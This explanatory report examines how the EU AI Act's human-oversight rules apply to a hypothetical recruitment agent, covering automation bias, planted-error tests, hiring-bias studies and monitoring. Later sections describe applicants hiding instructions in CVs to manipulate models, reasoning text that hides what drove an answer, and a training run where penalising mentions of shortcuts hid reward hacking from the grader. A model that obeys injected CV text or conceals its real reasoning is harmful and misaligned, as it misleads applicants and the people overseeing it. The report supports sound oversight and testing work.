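Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly where a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the requirement as a duty to notify, which might mean showing recruiters a banner that says AI can make mistakes.

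Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that make automation bias less likely, rather than only awareness of it. The word "aware" in the text counts against their reading, and they concede that the weak wording may reflect the uncertain state of the science. Their reading is still better, because awareness of the bias does not help anyone oversee a system effectively if it changes nothing.

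Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act's division of duties poorly matches the causes of automation bias. Only the article on the provider's duties mentions the bias, but workload, training and accountability for outcomes also affect it, and the deployer controls these as the employer. They therefore read a matching duty into the deployer's obligations under Article 26.

In its review of earlier work, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a recruiter confirms an unjustified rejection. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, as when a recruiter fails to notice that the agent skipped every application with a scanned attachment. The second error is probably harder to avoid, because nothing on the screen prompts the recruiter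 to check.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment on this bias in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. So if the software company builds a screen where confirming a rejection takes one click but overriding it requires a form with written reasons, reviewers will be less likely to correct the agent's mistakes.

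Other results are less alarming. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a randomly assigned recommendation from an AI decision aid, and could then change their answer. They switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group (143 cases) and 3.9% in the other (20 cases). In both groups, people rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission.

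Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments on explainable AI, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where domain experts did tasks close to their real work, the studies found much weaker bias or none. This is mildly reassuring about experienced recruiters, although an expert with 390 files to clear may start to show the same bias as the online workers.

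None of these experiments tested recruiters using a language model's ranking, so the software company cannot assume that their rates apply to its agent. They are more useful as a guide to design. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An agent's two fluent sentences about a six-page CV are therefore unlikely to reduce over-reliance unless the screen also marks the passages a recruiter needs to check them. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. For a sample of applications, the agent could hide its score until the recruiter has recorded a decision.

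Overseers can also do harm by distrusting a system too much, as when a recruiter rejects a correct ranking of applicants on a hunch. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may have an incentive to push overseers towards such overcorrection, because Article 14 mentions only automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

### Testing oversight with planted errors

It is hard to prove afterwards that automation bias caused a bad decision. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision will rarely show this bias, and they expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. A provider can get better evidence by testing beforehand.

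Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe methods ranging from checklists to empirical tests. With a checklist, an assessor checks whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a system can pass even if its overseers catch no errors. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. Such tests require money and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that empirical tests could be the "gold standard" for dealing with automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would prescribe them for every high-risk system.

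In a fairly simple version of the test, the software company plants known errors. It prepares 500 invented applications with the agent's decisions attached. Of these decisions, 450 are right and 50 are clearly wrong, for example because the agent has recorded a required licence as missing when the CV lists it. Recruiters work through the batch at their usual speed and on their usual screens, knowing that tests happen but not which files contain errors. Because the applicants are invented, no real person can lose a job because of the test.

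Suppose the recruiters catch 30 of the 50 errors. The detection rate is 60%, but with only 50 errors this is a rough estimate. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of planted errors and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

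With $\hat{p} = 0.6$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%, so the recruiters may be missing anywhere from about 28% to 54% of the errors. Narrowing the margin to about ±5 percentage points would take roughly 370 planted errors. The formula assumes that each detection is independent, so if two tired recruiters account for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is larger.

The detection rate determines the share of errors that get through, but the number also depends on how often the agent is wrong, which has to be measured in a separate test of the system. If the agent makes $N$ decisions with error rate $e$, and recruiters detect a share $d$ of the errors, the expected number that get through is $N \times e \times (1-d)$. With 1,000 decisions, a 5% error rate and 60% detection, that is 20 errors, with a range of 14 to 27 across the interval for $d$. An employer told only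 that "a recruiter reviews every decision" would probably expect far fewer.

The test can also help estimate how many errors recruiters missed. If they correct 30 real mistakes in a month and their detection rate is 60%, the agent probably made about 50, so about 20 got through. Given the interval around the detection rate, the number missed could be between 11 and 35. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. They are likely to be easier to spot, because the designers can plant only the types of mistake they already know about.

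A good detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a recruiter who overturned every decision would catch all 50 errors. If the recruiters overturn 30 wrong decisions and 45 of the 450 correct ones, their false alarm rate is only 10%, but only 40% of the 75 decisions they overturned were wrong.

To find out whether automation bias causes the misses, the company can give the same applications to similar recruiters without showing them the agent's decisions. If they judge 45 of the 50 difficult files correctly, against 30 for the recruiters who saw the agent's decisions, the gap of 30 percentage points (95% interval roughly 14 to 46) suggests that the agent's advice is leading recruiters to misjudge files they could have judged correctly alone. If both groups get 30 right, the files themselves are hard, and warnings about automation bias will not help.

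*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes another measure from earlier research. The measure counts how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice.

Some failures are hard to plant because people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview, the ratio is 75% and the system fails the provider's test, but the difference is one person. The employer may reasonably consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. Planted errors should therefore have an undisputed right answer, and the company will need other methods for fairness.

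The Act sets no pass mark. An error detection rate of 60% might be acceptable for interview times but far too low for automatic rejections. The software company would be sensible to set the required rate before the test, based on the harm a missed error would cause and the number of decisions. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company can justify any design in hindsight as the best possible one.

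A poor result may be due to the screen or the number of files rather than a lack of training, and asking for more approvals tends to make approval fatigue worse. The employer should also repeat the test with its own recruiters, because a provider's trial shows only that people can oversee the agent under the trial's conditions, which may be calmer than those in the employer's HR department.

### Standards and guidelines

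Providers would normally get this kind of detail from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's research service, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

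One standard, EN 18286, is now ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, which BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links to Article 17 of the Act. A software company that follows the standard will have orderly procedures, but following it creates no presumption that the company's recruiters can oversee the agent.

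The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to an earlier entry in the catalogue of ISS, Serbia's standards institute. The committee has since divided the work. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version of Part 1 sent out for comment in May, covers only logging. Smith (2026) therefore connects it with Article 12 in *Two standards, one architecture*.

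Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. According to the project listing for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from Germany's standards body, DIN, the draft is dated September 2026 and contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight. The draft is not specific to any sector, so it seems unlikely to specify what detection rate a recruitment company should aim for. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, which would at least oblige providers to keep up with the experiments.

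On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to be more open about how EU AI standards are developed.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements but does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026. Annex IV already requires a provider's technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. That assessment would be a good place to report the results of a planted-error test, including poor ones.

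## Understanding the abilities and limits of a system whose model is opaque

The planted-error test measures how well recruiters catch the agent's mistakes, but recruiters also need to know beforehand what the agent does well and badly. Under Article 14(4)(a), in the European Commission's edition, overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Because the model inside the recruitment agent is opaque, whether recruiters can meet this requirement depends largely on what counts as understanding.

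### What the overseer has to understand

Nobody can reliably tell a recruiter how a large language model computes its answers, down to the features inside the network that produced a score of 62. But the recruiter might know how the whole agent behaves on its task, for example that it reads ordinary CVs well but misses qualifications in scanned ones. They might also notice that it behaved differently last night. Most drivers don't know how their brake software works, but they know how the car stops on a wet road and notice when it starts pulling to the left.

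Point (a) is best read as requiring overseers to know how the agent behaves and to be able to notice changes in that behaviour, but not to know the model's internals. It covers only the relevant capacities and limitations of the *system*. Overseers must know what to expect before they can detect "unexpected performance", and for an opaque model that expectation has to come from tests. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, on the instructions for use, supports this reading. The instructions must always state the system's level of accuracy, but they must describe its technical ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Parliament and the Council evidently accepted that some high-risk systems would have no such ability.

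The best counterargument is a recital in *AI Act Documents*, under which the design should enable deployers to understand how the system "works". But a recital cannot add a duty that the articles lack, and the same sentence refers to the system's strengths and limitations too. A recruiter can also understand how the agent works in an ordinary sense, by knowing the steps it takes between receiving a CV and sending an email. The software company can explain these steps on one page, and it should, because some mistakes happen in the software around the model.

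Under this reading, the company doesn't have to do the impossible, but testing matters much more. *Article 9*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers to test a system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The company therefore has to choose its pass marks before it sees the results.

### Why benchmark scores are not enough

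The easiest evidence to obtain about the agent is the underlying model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The research group Epoch AI has compared such scores with the models' performance on Epoch's own work, graded by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high place on the index therefore does not show that a model can do a particular job acceptably.

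*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from an earlier round of the same project, suggests some reasons. It points out that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that need judgement. Epoch also removed one task, making basic charts, because the best model could do it acceptably in one try most of the time. So a model can be ready for one task but not for a neighbouring one. Recruitment involves both clearly defined tasks, such as checking a CV for a driving licence, and tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether eight years in a related trade can replace a degree. Epoch's percentages come from one research organisation's work and do not carry over to recruitment, but models' abilities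 are probably uneven there too.

An overall score hides this unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It led on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Some benchmarks are also unreliable. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in its latest reviews, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge four more.

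Evidence from recruitment is more directly useful. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs in India. They started with CVs that met every requirement, then made versions that lacked one or more required qualifications or had extra ones. When asked to check the qualifications one by one, all four models reliably detected the additions, but their detection rates for missing required qualifications ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

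All four models also picked the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. The same score also meant different things from different models. The cut-off score that best matched a model's own decisions to shortlist or reject was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. If the software company changed models and kept its old cut-off, different people would get interviews.

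Randomness is also hard to remove from a model's answers. Many model providers let customers set a "temperature" of zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words, but answers can still vary between calls. Roy and colleagues therefore sent each CV 20 times at that setting. An applicant close to the cut-off may pass on one call and fail on the next.

Finally, an applicant can include instructions in a CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page, to shortlist them. This can work because the CV is part of the same prompt as the company's own instructions. Without protection, three of the four models in the study frequently followed such instructions. A warning to treat the CV as content, combined with special characters between the CV's words, greatly reduced the problem for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone stopped every attack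 tested. Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the inserted instructions despite both measures. The company therefore can't assume that a defence that worked with one model will work with another. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems are also legally required to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs.

### Bias varies with the model and the wording

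Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications for real American jobs that were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs and answered only yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured the Black-sounding names by between 0.6 and 3.0 points, and the other six showed no gap that remained significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap.

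A software company that read only the older research would look for the wrong bias. Even two models from one family can differ. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while the bigger Llama-3.3-70B had essentially none. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment, which it probably also is under EU discrimination law.

The wording of a job posting can matter as much as the applicant's details. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording for six models. Postings that stressed traits such as assertiveness and independence lowered the scores of female candidates, and more cooperative wording partly reversed this. Coded exclusionary language had a large negative effect on the scores of non-White candidates. In the running example, the employer writes the job description,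 so it could introduce a bias that the software company never saw in its tests.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that newer models mostly favour women, but the experiments differed in important ways. One used names, a fixed prompt and yes-or-no answers. The other used scores and candidates with an explicit demographic label, and that label was the main cause of the effect. Both findings may well be right for their own set-ups, which is a good reason to test the actual product with employers' real advertisements.

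Individual results can also be odd even when a system shows no bias on average. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames. Yet GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The gap may be due to chance rather than bias, but the applicant could miss out on an interview either way.

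*Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases across language models to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring. If many employers use agents with similar biases, some applicants may be rejected nearly everywhere, a harm that no single company's tests would reveal because each agent looks tolerable alone.

### A test programme for the recruitment agent

The company should test the complete agent, with its real prompts, its orchestration software and its tools connected to a dummy mailbox and calendar. Roy and colleagues likewise treat readiness as a property of the configured system, because a change to the prompt, the form of the output or the screening rules can alter behaviour as much as a change of model. A reasonable programme might look like this:

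| Test | What the company feeds in | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 600 applications in the mix of jobs, languages and file types that employers receive | Missed qualifications and wrong scores |
| Results by group | Pairs of applications that differ only in a name, a career break or a similar detail | How often one passes and the other fails |
| Difficult inputs | Scans, two-column layouts, foreign degrees, translated CVs, hidden instructions | Failure rate for each type |
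| Repeated runs | 100 applications, 20 times each | Spread of scores, and how many applicants cross the cut-off |
| Complete runs | Applications taken from the inbox through to the final email | Wrong emails, double bookings, skipped files |

The company needs correct answers to compare the agent's with, and past hiring decisions are a poor source because they may contain the discrimination that the test is meant to find. Altered CVs avoid much of this problem. The score should not rise when the company removes a required qualification from a CV, or fall when it adds a relevant one. Even this is open to dispute, since average agreement was 81% when Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to check their altered CVs.

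An employer in Brussels or Vienna may receive applications in five languages, so the effect of language on CV scores deserves more attention than it usually gets. The company can translate 50 CVs and check whether their scores change.

Group tests need large samples. If two applications in a pair get the same answer, the pair reveals nothing about bias, so a standard method, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs with different answers. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the first group's application passes, and $c$ the number in which only the second group's does:

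$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs, and about two-thirds of those favoured the White-sounding name. With only 500 pairs, a similar agent would typically produce about 29 different answers, split 20 to 9. That gives $(11-1)^2/29 \approx 3.4$, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The company could truthfully report that it found no significant bias in an agent as biased as the worst American result from 2023 in that study. It would need somewhat more than 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

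Nannini and colleagues list draft European standards on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and on bias (prEN 18283), which may eventually settle some of these choices.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agent handles 300 test applications and never emails the wrong person. It is tempting to conclude that it never will. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

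$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The agent could still fail in about 1% of cases. For an employer with 400 applications a night, that is up to four misdirected emails a night on average. After $n$ tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so the company needs about 3,000 such tests to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

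The limit is much weaker for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 applications came from people with career breaks, finding no failures among them is still compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%. Repeated runs don't help, because sending 15 CVs 20 times each gives 300 results but covers only 15 applicants. The calculation also assumes that the test applications resemble the real ones, which they may not if the company wrote them all itself.

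The other calculation concerns sequences of steps. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to handle one application, such as opening the file, extracting the text, checking each criterion, saving the score, finding a free hour in the calendar and writing the email. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is:

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$$

At least one step then fails in about 18% of the 400 applications, or about 73. To get all 20 steps right 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time.

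Failures in an agent's steps are often not independent. If one bad file causes several steps to fail together, more of the other applications have no failure than the formula predicts. If all 20 steps always failed together, 99% of applications would have no failure. Errors can also make later errors more likely. A step that succeeds 99% of the time on clean data may do much worse on a CV whose text the agent has already garbled, and the share of applications with no failure can then fall below 82%. Some failed steps, however, do no harm because the software retries them.

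PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, a trade press report, describes the same gap in finance work, where an agent may answer a single question correctly but then fail to turn the answer into a finished report. It is safest to test complete runs as well as single steps. If 300 complete runs finish without a failure, the 1% limit applies to the whole process, and the company doesn't need to assume anything about how the steps interact.

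### Instructions a recruiter can use

Under Article 13(3), the instructions for use must include the provider's contact details, the system's intended purpose, and its tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, the oversight measures, any changes the provider planned at the time of the conformity assessment, and the necessary maintenance. Where relevant, they must explain how to collect and read the logs. Information about input data and about performance for particular groups is required "when appropriate".

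A company would struggle to defend using those two words to keep unflattering group results to itself. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, the technical documentation, which the authorities can inspect, must cover accuracy for the specific groups on which the system is intended to be used. The company must therefore have the figures anyway, and in recruitment it is difficult to see when withholding them from the employer would be appropriate.

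The instructions must also be both "concise" and "complete", which pull in different directions. The company could put the full results in an annex for the employer's specialists and write one page for the recruiter. Assuming that the agent holds each rejection until a recruiter releases it, and with invented results, that page might include the following:

> The agent ranks applicants for office and warehouse jobs from CVs in English or German. Do not use it for other jobs or languages, because there are no test results for them. In 18 of 600 test applications (3%; the true rate is probably between 1.9% and 4.7%), the agent missed a required qualification that was in the CV. Before you release a rejection for a missing qualification, search the CV for that qualification. With scanned CVs, the agent missed a qualification in 12 of 60 tests (20%), so read every scanned CV yourself. The score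 can change by up to 5 points when the agent reads the same CV again. Treat applicants within 5 points of each other as equal, and read every CV within 5 points of the cut-off. A CV with a career break of a year or more scores 6 points lower on average than the same CV without one. Read every such CV that scores up to 10 points below the cut-off. In 300 complete tests, the agent never emailed the wrong applicant, but it could still do so in up to about 1 case in 100. If this happens, pause the agent and call the support line.

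Each limit is paired with an action the recruiter can take. A warning such as "accuracy may vary with the quality of the input" is true of every system and does not help the recruiter decide which files to open.

The paragraph on career breaks should worry the company, though, because women take such breaks more often than men, so the lower scores could amount to indirect discrimination. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, and informing the deployer does not replace that step. The company could, for instance, have the orchestration software remove employment dates before the model scores the CV, then run the paired test again. It may rely on a warning only for the risk that remains after such design changes, and only if that risk is acceptable.

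Article 9(5) also requires the provider to consider the technical knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have. It would be sensible to give the draft page to a few recruiters, ask what they would do with a scanned CV that scored 48, and rewrite the page if they can't answer.

### What monitoring can show a non-expert

Test results give the recruiter a baseline for the agent's daily behaviour. The law firm Bristows recommends continuously monitoring how an agent's behaviour departs from the state in which the provider assessed it, and automatically flagging changes that cross a threshold. The recruiter does not need to understand statistics if the software company builds this comparison into the screen.

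Shifts in scores are the easiest sign to display. Suppose 35% of applicants normally pass the cut-off. With 400 applications a night and a similar mix of applicants, the nightly pass rate will almost always stay between 28% and 42% (three standard errors either way). If it falls to 22%, the screen can show a plain message with last night's rate and the usual range.

The fall may mean that weaker candidates applied. To find out, the company can have the agent score the same 50 invented applications every night. If their scores hold steady, the applicants or the job descriptions have probably changed. If their scores fall too, the fault is in the agent, perhaps because the model provider has updated the model.

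Refusals and missing data need separate counts. A model sometimes declines to answer or returns text without a score, and a scanned attachment may reach it as an empty page. Badly written software could record any of these as a score of zero, making the applicant look unqualified. Models can make the same mistake. In a pilot experiment that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The recruitment agent should list unread files separately and never rank them.

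Unusual tool calls are often the clearest warning, because a recruiter knows what the agent ought to be doing. An email to an address that is not in any application, or an interview booked for a Sunday night, is wrong regardless of what caused it. Bristows advises providers to keep an inventory of the external actions an agent can take. The software can then block any action not on the list and flag permitted actions that are unusually frequent.

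If the screen tracks four independent measures, and each leaves its normal range by chance on 5% of nights, the recruiter will get a false alarm on nearly one night in five and will soon stop reading the warnings. With the wider range of three standard errors, a false alarm comes about once every three months, but the system will miss some smaller changes. Since Article 14(4)(a) covers "addressing" anomalies as well as detecting them, each warning should also include instructions for the recruiter, such as holding the night's rejections and reading ten of them.

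This kind of monitoring detects changes, so it will not show that an agent has scored applicants with career breaks too low since its first day. Only testing before the system is marketed, or a recruiter who reads the rejected applications, will reveal that error.

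## Interpreting the outputs of a language model

A recruiter who opens a rejected application usually sees a score and a few sentences of reasons. Under Article 14(4)(c), the recruiter must be able "to correctly interpret" this output. When the output comes from a language model, the sentences seem to explain the score but may have little to do with how the model produced it.

### The score, the reasons and the cause

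Suppose Marta applies for a job as a warehouse planner. The agent scores her CV at 62, below the cut-off of 65, and rejects her. The score and the rejection are the output.

If the orchestration software then prompts the model to explain the score, the model gives a reason after the fact, such as "limited experience with inventory software". Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The cause of the score is whatever in the prompt and the model's computation made it 62 and not 70. It could be the limited software experience, but it could also be a 14-month gap between jobs or the layout of the CV.

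Only an experiment, or a look inside the model, can provide direct evidence of the cause.

The explanations a language model gives after answering are the easiest to get wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation was a shortcut that roughly added "something near 36" to "something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits and didn't mention the shortcut.

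An explanation is "faithful" if it correctly describes what led the model to its output. Barez and colleagues break this down into four conditions:

- Changing a step in the reasoning should change the answer (causal relevance).
- The answer should depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else (causal dependence).
- The account should include every important cause (completeness).
- The steps should meet the proper standards, such as logic (soundness), although a faithful account of bad reasoning will fail this one.

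For Marta, completeness matters most, because an account that mentions the software but omits the career break could mislead the recruiter even if every sentence in it is true.

### How far to trust the reasoning text

The usual reference point is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an answer suggested by the user and one hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, the study checked whether the reasoning text mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a recruiter shouldn't take length as a sign of careful reasoning.

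Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The choice of model matters a lot, but small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem.

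A hint in an exam question is very different from a CV. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines a situation closer to an agent's. In the study, 15 open-weight models received clues to a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The clue appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. When the answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor it.

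In all 15 models, the reasoning text disclosed the clue less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when it was raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. The rates don't carry over to recruitment, because judging an applicant is a different task from pleasing a user. But a CV is a raw document that reaches the recruitment agent through a tool, and the reasoning text disclosed the clue least often in that combination.

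*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard benchmark questions without planted clues. Reasoning can also look responsible while the model is doing a different task from the one it was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source document. In one set of tests, 65.1% of the Claude model's reasoning texts contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from the source. A recruitment model might similarly produce reasoning that long experience is as good as the licence an employer requires, and score the CV accordingly. The screen should show this reasoning next to the employer's criterion, because a recruiter who saw only the reasoning would find it sensible.

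*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier research, that reasoning text deserves more trust when the model needs it to do the task. A model probably needs written steps to add up experience from five overlapping jobs. It may not need them to form an overall impression of a CV, and may then fix the score early and continue producing reasoning text afterwards.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a good grade without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shortcut-related terms became 61% rarer in the reasoning,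 while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first. A software company that fine-tunes its model could make the same mistake by penalising any reasoning that mentions an applicant's age. The mentions would probably disappear, but age might still affect the score.

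Newer models' reasoning may be harder to follow from their outputs. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Barez and colleagues still recommend using reasoning text for communication and monitoring, which seems right if the recruiter treats it as a lead to investigate. The recruiter has good reason to reopen Marta's file if the text focuses on the gap in her employment, but learns very little about whether the gap mattered if the text never mentions it.

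### What a customer of a hosted model receives

If the software company uses the model through a hosted interface, it may receive only a summary of the reasoning text, or just the answer. For example, according to Google Cloud's documentation, customers of its Gemini 3 models can choose how much the model reasons, and their software must include "thought signatures" in its requests. Neither the setting nor the signatures give a recruiter any reasoning to read.

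A summary can also leave out something that influenced the model's answer. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of answers. A product that displays only the answer would therefore omit most of these acknowledgements.

This is a good argument for choosing a model whose full reasoning the company can log, which depends largely on its contract with the model provider. No recruiter will read several pages for each of 400 applicants, but a second model could search the logs for mentions of age, family or nationality. The benefit may be modest. When Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers that followed a user's preference, access to the reasoning text detectably helped only when the clue to that preference was in the user's message. Access to the reasoning also helped the weaker GPT-4o-mini when the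 clue came from a tool.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes as it runs. Much of a language model consists of small units called neurons, which each produce a number, called an activation, for every piece of text. For years, researchers commonly thought that single neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be interpretable.

Several results from late 2026 challenge that view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge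 model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

A model can be hard to interpret even if each of its parts is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models and found that the larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

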